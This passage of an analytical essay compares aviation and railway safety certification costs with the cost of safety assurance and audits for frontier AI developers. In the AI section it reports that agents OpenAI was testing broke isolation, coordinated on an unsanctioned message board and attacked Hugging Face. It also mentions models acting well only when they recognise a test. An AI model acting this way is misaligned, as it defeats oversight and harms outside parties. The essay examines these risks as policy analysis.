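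The result depends heavily on how well the device works. If it prevented only 1 percent of the deaths, delaying it would lead to about four more deaths, and faults that killed one person per 16 million hours would cancel the benefit of lighter approval.

Faults are also more dangerous in some devices than in others. When an angle-of-attack indicator goes blank, the pilot still has the airplane's original stall warning and airspeed indicator. A display that replaces the attitude indicator, which shows whether the wings are level, can kill a pilot in cloud if it freezes or slowly drifts.

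### Cheap displays for home-built airplanes

US light aircraft are a useful test because Americans who build their own airplanes may install uncertified instruments, while the owner of a factory-built Cessna normally needs the FAA to have approved both the instrument and its installation in that model.

Dynon's EFIS-D10A, a 4-inch screen that shows attitude, airspeed and altitude, cost less than $2,300 in 2016, according to AIN's *EAA Gets STC for ASTM'd Dynon EFIS in Certified Aircraft* (2016). Aspen Avionics' Evolution display, a common choice for older certified airplanes, had a list price of about $10,000, but it did more, so the fourfold gap overstates the price of approval. Garmin's G5 is a closer comparison. Garmin introduced it in 2016 at about $1,200 for home-built airplanes and, a few months later, at about $2,150 for certified ones. The certified version cost about 1.8 times as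 much, though it included some extra parts and the FAA had already begun to relax its rules.

In April 2016 the Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA), which represents amateur builders, obtained approval to install Dynon's D10A in several Cessna and Piper models. The FAA had never before let a display without the usual equipment approval replace a primary attitude indicator. EAA (2016) says the D10A was verified against an industry standard and flight-tested in EAA's Cessna 172 while the FAA observed. EAA sold the approval to its members for $100, according to AviationPros' *Accessible Safety STC Adds More Aircraft, More Devices* (2016). That added about 4 percent to the price of the display. By July the FAA had expanded the approval to more Cessna and Piper models and to a 7-inch Dynon display that Kitplanes (2016) listed from $3,195.

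This is good evidence that approval requirements had kept affordable equipment out of certified airplanes, since the product already existed and owners could buy it almost as soon as the rules allowed. When Dynon later won approval to put its full SkyView HDX panel in the Cessna 172, its president said builders of uncertified aircraft had been able to buy the company's systems for over 15 years. Certification may not explain the whole delay, because Dynon might have started in the simpler market anyway. Dynon says more than 15,000 experimental and light-sport aircraft have its displays, but it does not appear to publish a figure for certified aircraft.

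Certification did not keep electronic displays out of new airplanes. In 2002, Cirrus became the first major manufacturer to deliver airplanes with them. In 2006, manufacturers delivered 2,540 piston airplanes, and 92 percent had electronic displays. But at that rate of production, replacing a fleet of 200,000 would take almost 80 years. Approval costs therefore matter most to people who want to upgrade an old airplane, which may be worth only a few times the price of a certified display.

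### Lighter rules for light aircraft

The FAA began with angle-of-attack indicators. In February 2014, two of its managers set out a short approval process for indicators that no regulation requires (Hempe and Seipel, *Approval of Non-Required Angle of Attack (AoA) Indicator Systems*). The manufacturer certifies in a letter that its product meets a standard from ASTM International, an industry standards body, and that the company has a suitable quality system. The FAA may accept that statement without auditing the factory. A qualitative review of what happens if the device fails is usually enough.

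In return, the indicator must be independent of the aircraft's certified systems, except for electrical power and mounting. It must carry a label saying it is not a primary instrument, and pilots may not use it to justify slower approaches or shorter landings. These conditions make a blank screen fairly harmless, although a pilot might still trust a wrong reading.

Observers disagreed about how much the policy helped owners. EAA's *FAA Releases Relaxed AoA Policy for GA Aircraft* (2014) welcomed the policy, saying it allowed installation as a minor modification. Flying's *AoA For The Masses?* objected that the policy had not streamlined installation approval. Hempe and Seipel left a mechanic to determine whether the device suited a particular airplane, by means such as a minor alteration or a separate FAA field approval.

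In 2016 the FAA extended the idea to other optional equipment, such as terrain warnings, smoke detectors and backup attitude indicators. The FAA's *Approval of Non-Required Safety Enhancing Equipment (NORSEE)* (2016) requires an applicant to assume that the device will fail, however unlikely that is, and show that the effect would be no worse than "minor". Anything more hazardous needs a fuller safety assessment. Limiting the policy to devices that can do little damage thus avoids most of the work of showing that they are reliable.

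Uptake was slow at first. Croft (2019), in *Seeing NORSEE Benefits*, counted about a dozen approvals in the first three years. They included a multifunction display, as well as tablet mounts and USB chargers, which are unlikely to prevent many deaths. The founder of AeroVonics, which made the display, estimated that developing a product and bringing it to market cost about 90 percent less than under the traditional process, but he could not claim a similar saving in time. Rosen, which makes sun visors, got its first approval in a month and a half instead of the usual year and a half to two years. The traditional process had cost Rosen only a couple of thousand dollars per product, and the company did not yet know whether its customers would pay less. Autopilots that move the primary flight controls did not qualify for NORSEE approval.

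The rules for whole airplanes changed in August 2017. An industry-led committee had proposed an overhaul of Part 23, the design rules for small airplanes, that would double safety and halve costs, according to *FAA*, an article by the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association. FAA's *Revision of Airworthiness Standards for Normal, Utility, Acrobatic, and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2016) replaced detailed design requirements with statements of the result a design must achieve. For example, it replaced 32 rules about the design and placement of instruments with one rule that instrument markings must be conspicuous and clear. Manufacturers can show compliance through industry standards or propose their own method.

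This freedom created work for the regulator. GAO's *Aviation Certification* (2020) found that FAA staff were unsure how much detail to demand, which contributed to delays. It also reported that the agency had identified only 29 completed, current or expected projects under the new rules by February 2020. In April 2026 the FAA was still giving GAO evidence of new guidance on how staff should document their concerns. GAO also found that the FAA had no measures of the new rules' effect on safety and cost and no plan to develop any, so in 2020 nobody could tell whether the agency was on course to double safety or halve costs.

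The FAA's MOSAIC rule of July 2025 expands the light-sport category, in which manufacturers declare that their aircraft meet industry standards instead of obtaining a type certificate, the FAA's usual approval of a design. The category dates from 2004 and had generally excluded airplanes heavier than 1,320 pounds. MOSAIC replaces the weight limit with a limit on stall speed and allows airplanes with up to four seats. Its provisions for new aircraft took effect in July 2026, too recently to affect accident statistics.

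No one appears to have published a measured effect of any of these reforms on accidents.

### Did glass cockpits make flying safer?

The argument assumes that the delayed equipment would have saved lives. The NTSB tested this assumption for "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace the traditional dials. Its investigators expected to find that they improved safety. They studied 8,364 single-engine piston airplanes built from 2002 to 2006, 5,516 with glass cockpits and 2,848 with dials. AeroSafety World's *No Measurable Improvement* (2010) reports that these airplanes had 266 accidents from 2002 to 2008, 62 of them fatal.

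The investigators also used an FAA survey of flying activity to calculate accident rates for 2006 and 2007. Plane & Pilot gives the results per 100,000 flight hours:

| | Glass cockpit | Dials |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Fatal accidents | 1.03 | 0.43 |

The NTSB concluded in its *Safety Recommendation* (2010) that glass cockpits had not yet brought the expected improvement in safety. The fatal accident rate was 2.4 times as high with glass cockpits as with conventional instruments, though this figure was based on few accidents.

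Pilots used the two kinds of airplane differently. Flight schools made more use of the airplanes with dials, and training produces many hard landings but few deaths. Owners of glass-cockpit airplanes took longer trips and flew more in cloud, where accidents are more often fatal. But the glass-cockpit pilots involved in accidents had more experience and better qualifications, which should have helped them.

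The NTSB study compared flights by purpose. Both groups had equally low fatal rates in training, but the glass-cockpit group had a higher rate on personal and business flights. AOPA's *NTSB report on glass cockpits leaves unanswered questions* was therefore too harsh in complaining that the study had ignored the purpose of the flights. But a personal flight can be a sunny trip around the local airfield or a long journey through cloud at night, so comparing purposes did not rule out differences in the kind of flying each group did.

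The mix of airplanes may matter even more. In *The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, Kenny, an analyst at AOPA's safety institute, compared airplanes with glass cockpits to those with dials within groups of similar models, using accidents from 2001 to 2010. Flight hours for each model were unavailable, so the rates below are fatal accidents per 1,000 aircraft-years, calculated from Kenny's counts.

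| Airplanes | Share of dial fleet's service | Share of glass fleet's service | Fatal rate, dials | Fatal rate, glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna 172 and Piper PA-28 | 39% | 14% | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Larger or more complex older designs | 57% | 34% | 1.19 | 0.75 |
| Cirrus and Columbia | 4% | 51% | 1.93 | 1.80 |
| All three groups | 100% | 100% | 1.10 | 1.27 |

Glass has fewer fatal accidents for its time in service in each group but more overall. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because the fast Cirrus and Columbia designs, which had the highest fatal accident rate with either kind of instrument, made up half of the glass fleet's time in service and almost none of the dial fleet's. The NTSB had chosen the same makes and models for both groups, but Kenny points out that it did not account for how the mix changed as manufacturers moved to glass.

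Kenny's figures don't prove that glass saves lives either. The older designs had 16 fatal accidents with glass, when about 25 would have been expected at the rates for dials, but Kenny considers the numbers too small to be sure of a difference. All three groups had more accidents during takeoffs, landings and aborted landings with glass, perhaps because pilots find moving tapes harder to read at a glance than needles, or spend too long looking at the screen. AOPA has since removed the report from its website, without giving a reason in its summary of the findings.

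New displays can also fail in new ways. In a 2007 accident in New Mexico, a blocked air-pressure tube removed the airspeed, altitude and climb readings from the pilot's screen. In a traditional cockpit, the blockage would have disabled only the airspeed indicator. The system indicated that a computer had failed but not why. In response, the NTSB recommended training on specific equipment and better information for pilots, which suggests that some of a display's benefit depends on training and information that cheaper approval can't provide.

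The NTSB studied only certified displays installed at the factory, so its findings are weak evidence about a $2,300 screen in a 1970s Cessna, where the alternative may be a worn mechanical gyroscope. The findings still show why a regulator shouldn't assume that equipment with an obvious safety purpose will reduce deaths.

### Positive train control

A second case is positive train control (PTC), which American railroads brought into full service five years late. PTC brakes a train automatically if the engineer is about to pass a stop signal or take a curve too fast. In September 2008 a commuter train ran a red signal in Chatsworth, California, and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress then required PTC by the end of 2015 on most main lines that carry passengers or certain toxic chemicals. In October 2015 it moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with possible extensions to 2020.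 The Federal Railroad Administration announced in December 2020 that PTC was working on all of the roughly 57,500 route-miles where it was required.

In its 2010 rule, the FRA estimated 20-year costs of $9.5 to $13.2 billion and safety benefits of $440 to $674 million, or about $20 of cost for each dollar of benefit. Industry groups later put actual spending at about $11.5 billion for the large freight railroads and more than $4 billion for commuter railroads. Most of that paid for radios, locomotive computers, trackside equipment and installation, and no published estimate separates out the cost of software approval.

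Several problems delayed PTC at the same time:

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Radio spectrum | Congress did not reserve frequencies for PTC, so commuter railroads had to find and buy or lease them |
| Antennas | In 2013 the federal communications regulator halted work on more than 20,000 antenna poles for about a year to arrange reviews of historic and tribal sites |
| Funding | Congress authorized $250 million in early grants but provided only $50 million |
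| Technology and installation | Railroads had to equip roughly 20,000 locomotives with systems that worked on one another's tracks, and some central software arrived late |
| Approval | A small FRA staff had to review a safety plan for each railroad's system |

Nobody has worked out how much of the five years each cause accounts for, and several overlapped. Approval was probably not the main reason railroads missed the 2015 deadline, because most were still installing and testing equipment. Congress also allowed the FRA to let railroads use PTC in regular service before certification, so a slow review did not necessarily keep a working system out of use.

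People died because of the delay. After the original deadline, at least eight people were killed in three accidents of a kind that PTC should prevent, in Texas in 2016, Washington State in 2017 and South Carolina in 2018. In the South Carolina accident, workers had switched off the signals to install PTC equipment. But spectrum, money and installation probably explain more of the delay than software approval does.

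### What data would decide the question

Light aircraft support the argument better than railroads do. Approval clearly raised prices and kept some products out of certified airplanes. The lighter approval process is reasonable for an optional device that can fail without disabling anything else, even if the benefit is uncertain, because such a device has few ways to kill anyone. The case for it is weaker for equipment that replaces a primary instrument or moves the controls. None of this evidence supports lighter approval for an airliner's flight controls, where one software fault could kill hundreds of people.

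To measure the benefit, researchers would need to know which aircraft have the equipment, when the owners installed it, and how many hours each aircraft flies in what conditions. They could then compare models that became eligible for a device early with similar models that became eligible later. In its 2016 policy, the FAA recommended a database of units shipped and users' reports, but researchers would also need records of flying time.

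Fatal accidents are so rare that even a study with perfect records could not detect a small benefit quickly. At one fatal accident per 1,000 aircraft-years, a study would need about 150,000 aircraft-years in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent reduction. The indicator in the example above prevents a tenth of loss-of-control deaths, or about 4 percent of all deaths. Detecting a reduction that small in all fatal accidents would take almost 10 million aircraft-years in each group, or about 160 years with 60,000 equipped aircraft. Counting only loss-of-control accidents would shorten this to about 60 years. Researchers could get an earlier indication by using recorded flight data to compare how often pilots with and without an indicator come close to a stall.

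The number of deaths from equipment faults is just as uncertain. The NTSB found several display malfunctions that nobody had been required to report, and concluded that the FAA's reporting system did not adequately capture such problems in small airplanes. A fair comparison would need reports of every serious malfunction in both strictly and lightly approved equipment, along with the hours each kind had flown.

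## What comparable assurance would cost frontier AI developers

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also face a choice between delaying a product and releasing it with undetected faults. They test their models before release, but no accepted standard like DO-178C specifies what evidence would be enough. The assurance tax is the extra money, labor, computing or time needed to produce such evidence.

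### Labor, computing and time

In avionics, engineers' time makes up most of the cost of software, so multiplying labor costs raises the cost of the whole project by almost the same factor. A frontier developer also spends heavily on computing, so the added cost can differ greatly depending on whether the multiplier applies to labor alone or to the whole budget.

Suppose a developer spends $500 million on engineers and $10 billion on computing for a new model, takes six months to build it, and loses $300 million in profit for each month of delay. These figures are invented. The table uses a multiplier of 2, the low end of the earlier estimate for Level A software at a disciplined company.

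| What doubles | Extra amount | Extra cost | Share of the $10.5 billion budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering labor | $500 million of work | $0.5 billion | 5% |
| Computing | $10 billion of computing | $10 billion | 95% |
| Calendar time | 6 months | $1.8 billion | 17% |

The first row is the fairest comparison because the aviation estimates mostly measure labor. Doubling the computing would be like training the model twice, which nobody proposes.

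Some safeguards do use computing for as long as the model is in service, though. Many developers run classifiers, smaller models that check requests and answers for signs of misuse. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that developers regularly disclose how they use their computers and that an independent auditor verify the figures. In their illustrative example, a developer moves computing away from making its models more capable:

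| Use of computing | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research to increase capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |

The last two rows rise from 8 to 22 percent of all computing, an increase of $1.4 billion for a company that spends $10 billion on computing. But most of the freed computing goes to paying customers, so the company might earn more in the short run while making slower progress. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself.

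### What carries over from certified software

Much of the safety evidence has a fixed cost, as it does for avionics. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon has to hire specialists and write tests, no matter how many customers it has.

The work also has to be repeated after changes. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer might add a tool, relax a filter or change the model's standing instructions without changing the model itself. If an auditor tested the model without web access and the company adds a browser the following week, the results no longer describe the product.

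An impact analysis could limit the repeated work. If a full round of evidence costs $5 million and the developer makes 20 significant changes a year, repeating everything would cost $100 million. If 16 of those changes need only a check costing $500,000, the total falls to $28 million. Limiting the work is easier for changes to filters and tools than for further training, which can alter the model's behavior in unexpected areas. Brundage and colleagues suggest reviewing slow-changing areas such as governance periodically, reviewing major releases and serious incidents as they occur, and monitoring the rest automatically.

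AI developers also have a reason to understate risk, as Boeing did when it rated the hazard of MCAS. A company that concludes its model can't carry out a serious cyberattack avoids the safeguards a more capable model would need. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, points out that blocking dangerous releases could discourage companies from running cyberattack tests at all, because a model might do something alarming in them. An auditor can insist on the tests but may hesitate to offend a paying client. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and people who move between auditors and developers to wait before starting the new job.

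A small trusted core could save money here too. For example, all of an AI agent's network connections could be forced through a 20,000-line gateway that allows only approved addresses. The gateway's code and requirements would both be ordinary, so a team could build it to a high integrity level or prove it correct, perhaps with AI writing the proof. Its guarantee wouldn't depend on the model behaving well. At the $147 a line estimated for the Brazilian flight controls, the gateway would cost about $2.9 million.

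But the gateway covers only one hazard. It can't stop the model from giving a user dangerous instructions in a permitted conversation, and the classifiers that screen for such instructions are trained models themselves. The isolation also has to work in practice. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

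### What does not carry over

DO-178C depends on requirements detailed enough to write code from, and nobody writes those for a trained model. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs score well. No requirement explains why a given weight has its value, so engineers cannot trace the weights back to requirements.

Structural coverage doesn't help much either. The program that runs a model performs mostly the same arithmetic for every input, so one question about cooking might execute nearly all of its code without showing anything about how the model responds to a question about explosives.

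Costs per line are meaningless for the same reason. If the program has 10,000 lines, certifying it at $100 a line would cost $1 million and produce no evidence about the model's behavior. Counting each of a trillion weights as a line would bring the cost to $100 trillion, close to the world's annual economic output.

A frontier model may also have a successor within months, so a thorough audit could finish after customers have moved on. An airliner's cockpit system may stay in production for decades, so evidence that took three years to produce remains useful. Rapid replacement is a practical reason to audit the company as well as the model. Brundage and colleagues add that a company may have a well-controlled public product and a much riskier model in internal use.

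Finally, frontier AI involves far more money. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned sale of shares, discloses computing commitments of roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). That is about 32,000 times the $25 million often quoted for a Level A program. The ratio is only a rough indication of scale because the commitments cover many models and customers, but a cost that would ruin an avionics startup could be trivial for a company of this size.

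### Safety cases and audit levels

Without detailed requirements, developers need another way to argue that a model is safe. The leading proposal is the safety case, the written argument that Rushby discussed for aircraft. Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe four kinds of argument a developer could make:

| Argument | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Inability | The model can't cause a catastrophe, even if someone tries to make it do so |
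| Control | Safeguards would stop it from causing one |
| Trustworthiness | It could cause one but wouldn't |
| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe |

Inability is probably the least expensive to show, because the developer can give the model difficult tasks and watch it fail. That argument no longer works once the model succeeds. A control argument then requires people to try to defeat the safeguards, and to try again whenever the safeguards change. A trustworthiness argument also requires the developer to rule out that the model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. The cost of a safety case is therefore likely to rise with each generation of models, even if the developer becomes more efficient at writing safety cases.

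Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits by outsiders:

| Level | Typical duration | Auditor's access | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through its normal interface, and some confidential information | Yes, after early pilots |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the system's internals, training logs, safety cases and staff in several departments | A near-term goal for leading companies |
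| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to the model's internals and authority to examine any concern | No |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance, so that auditors could detect deliberate deception | No |

An AAL describes how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the company's safeguards are poor. Despite the similar name, it doesn't set how much work the developer must do, as aviation's DAL does.

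Brundage and colleagues expect the higher levels to cost more because those levels take more of the auditor's and the company's time, but their descriptions of the levels include no prices. Invented team sizes can give a rough idea of the scale. If an auditor costs $500,000 a year, five auditors working for eight weeks would cost about $400,000, 15 working for six months would cost $3.8 million, and a permanent team of 40 would cost $20 million a year. The company would also have to pay its own staff to answer questions and its engineers to fix what the auditors found.

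Several contributors to the paper work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would probably get more work if audits became common. These contributors also have more experience with such work than most people.

### Audits required by law and evaluators inside companies

Illinois will be the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers' safety practices. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law requires an audit every year (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026), starting in 2028 (the law firm Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). A yearly audit of practices is a lighter burden than certifying every product.

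A shortage of qualified auditors may be a bigger obstacle to these audits than money. Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law relies on a profession that does not exist. Auditors would need to understand how developers train and test frontier models, and the developers want to hire the same people. Until more people have these skills, higher fees may mostly move auditors from one client to another.

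Some companies have already given outsiders access voluntarily. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a defined area of work. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask these organizations to delay publication.

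These arrangements are almost the reverse of the FAA's, which lets manufacturers' own employees act on the regulator's behalf. Neither company appears to have published what the arrangements cost. Six people's salaries would be negligible for Anthropic, so most of the burden probably comes from staff time and from anything the evaluators persuade the company to postpone.

### The dispute over the EU AI Act

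The best-known cost estimates for AI regulation concern the European Union's AI Act, and they differ mainly in their baselines. In a study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues (2021) estimated that the proposed rules would add about €29,000 to the cost of a "high-risk" system, such as software that screens job applicants. This was a 17 percent increase on the €170,000 they assumed the system cost. A company without a quality management system would also pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

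Mueller (2021) used these figures in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, a paper for the think tank Center for Data Innovation. Mueller estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and would cost a small company with one high-risk system up to €400,000. The second figure is almost exactly the study's highest estimate for setting up a new quality management system and maintaining it for a year.

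Researchers at CEPS, the think tank that had led the Commission's study, replied in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021). They said the 17 percent applied only to high-risk systems, which they expected to be 5 to 15 percent of all AI systems, and only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. A medical device maker, for example, normally has a quality management system already, whether or not it uses AI.

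None of this shows what a frontier developer would pay. The estimates predate the Act's rules for general-purpose models, and a percentage derived from a €170,000 product doesn't apply to one that costs billions. Seventeen percent of $10 billion in computing would be $1.7 billion, enough to employ 3,400 auditors for a year at $500,000 each.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

One developer has disclosed a delay to its schedule. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its models' alignment (how reliably they act as their developers intend) and the security that protects its model weights from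 theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

The delay involves all three kinds of cost. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to alignment and other projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). At an illustrative $1 million per person per year, that is more than $100 million of labor a year. Anthropic would have paid them anyway, so it loses the work they would otherwise have done.

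The computing cost depends on what the reserved machines do in the meantime. If they are worth $500 million a week and sit idle for six weeks, the company wastes $3 billion. If they serve customers or run other experiments, it may lose very little. Anthropic has not published a figure for this cost.

The next model may come out six weeks later than it would have. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. Research continues while the training run waits, so most of the delay doesn't hold up progress toward those capabilities. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

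Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this waiting period at 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also estimates the effect of such waits, using the AI Futures Project's model. The table gives both sets of results, assuming developers keep to the waiting period throughout.

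| Waiting period after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

Because each AI model helps to build the next, a short delay to every model can matter more than a single longer one. But researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable. The two sets of estimates agree partly because they come from the same underlying model, and Lifland stresses that they are highly uncertain.

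Critics consider these delays far too short for the danger. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days would total at most 84 days, whereas Amodei had argued in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

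It isn't clear that all six weeks count as assurance tax. The earlier test for aircraft was whether the product could have been ready sooner if nobody had required the evidence. Anthropic used the time partly to improve security and alignment, which is closer to fixing a problem than to documenting that there isn't one. Outsiders also have only the company's word that the run would otherwise have begun in November. A reader commenting on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether the company might have reached a point in its normal cycle when it needed its computers for other stages of training.

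### Can developers afford it?

Comparable assurance looks affordable when measured in auditors' fees. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If the $20 million estimate for a permanent audit team is ten times too low, the team would cost $200 million a year, or about 0.15 percent of the cash on hand.

Competition makes delays more burdensome. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it unless its rivals waited too. A month before Amodei's announcement, Mowshowitz interpreted the S-1 to mean that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators by itself but would slow down only if the whole industry did. The six-week delay goes somewhat further, but Amodei still wants legislation,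 which would spread the burden across competitors.

### Large companies and foreign rivals

As in avionics and signaling, a fixed cost burdens small companies most. A $20 million audit would cost 4 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.04 percent for one that earns $50 billion. Lawmakers can reduce this burden by exempting small companies. New York's RAISE Act, which requires safety frameworks and incident reports, applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

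Computing costs are probably a much larger barrier to entry at the frontier than auditing costs. A startup that can't raise $10 billion for computing is shut out whether or not it also needs $20 million for auditors. Vague rules could protect established companies more than high fees do. Westover expects safety cases to be complicated and to depend on unprincipled judgments, which would let auditors or regulators favor some developers over others.

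Development could also shift to countries that don't require such assurance. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of that lead, and a year's delay could eliminate it.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones and could steal American algorithms. If so, the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay, though no one has measured how much less. Amodei also wants to maintain controls on chip exports, which would slow Chinese developers directly.

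The two sides of this argument often assume very different delays. Amodei believes companies can make the risks very small with the right choices and a moderate slowdown. Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an international agreement. Competition between countries might allow a delay of a few weeks, but almost certainly not one of several years.

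### When the evidence does not exist

All of these calculations assume that a developer can buy the evidence it needs. But Westover argues that nobody currently knows, "even in theory", how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Under commercial pressure, auditors might then approve weak arguments, as happened with the Nimrod's safety case, and companies would continue as before with a stamp of approval.

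If Westover is right, the cost of assurance comparable to Level A is undefined for frontier AI developers. An avionics company can estimate what Level A will cost because regulators have agreed to accept a particular body of evidence. Without such an agreement, a frontier developer could spend ten times as much and still not know whether it had done enough.

Aviation's evidence has gaps too, as Daniels found, but regulators can point to decades of service with very few accidents caused by software. Frontier developers can't build a comparable record because each new model can do things its predecessors couldn't.

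Developers can still buy evidence on narrower questions, such as whether a weaker model can carry out a particular kind of attack, whether outsiders can steal the weights, or whether a company follows its own rules. Brundage and colleagues say lower-level audits are useful for finding honest mistakes but less likely to detect deliberate deception. Companies can't yet buy an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, and the paper asks governments, philanthropists and AI companies to pay for research and trials that would make those levels feasible.
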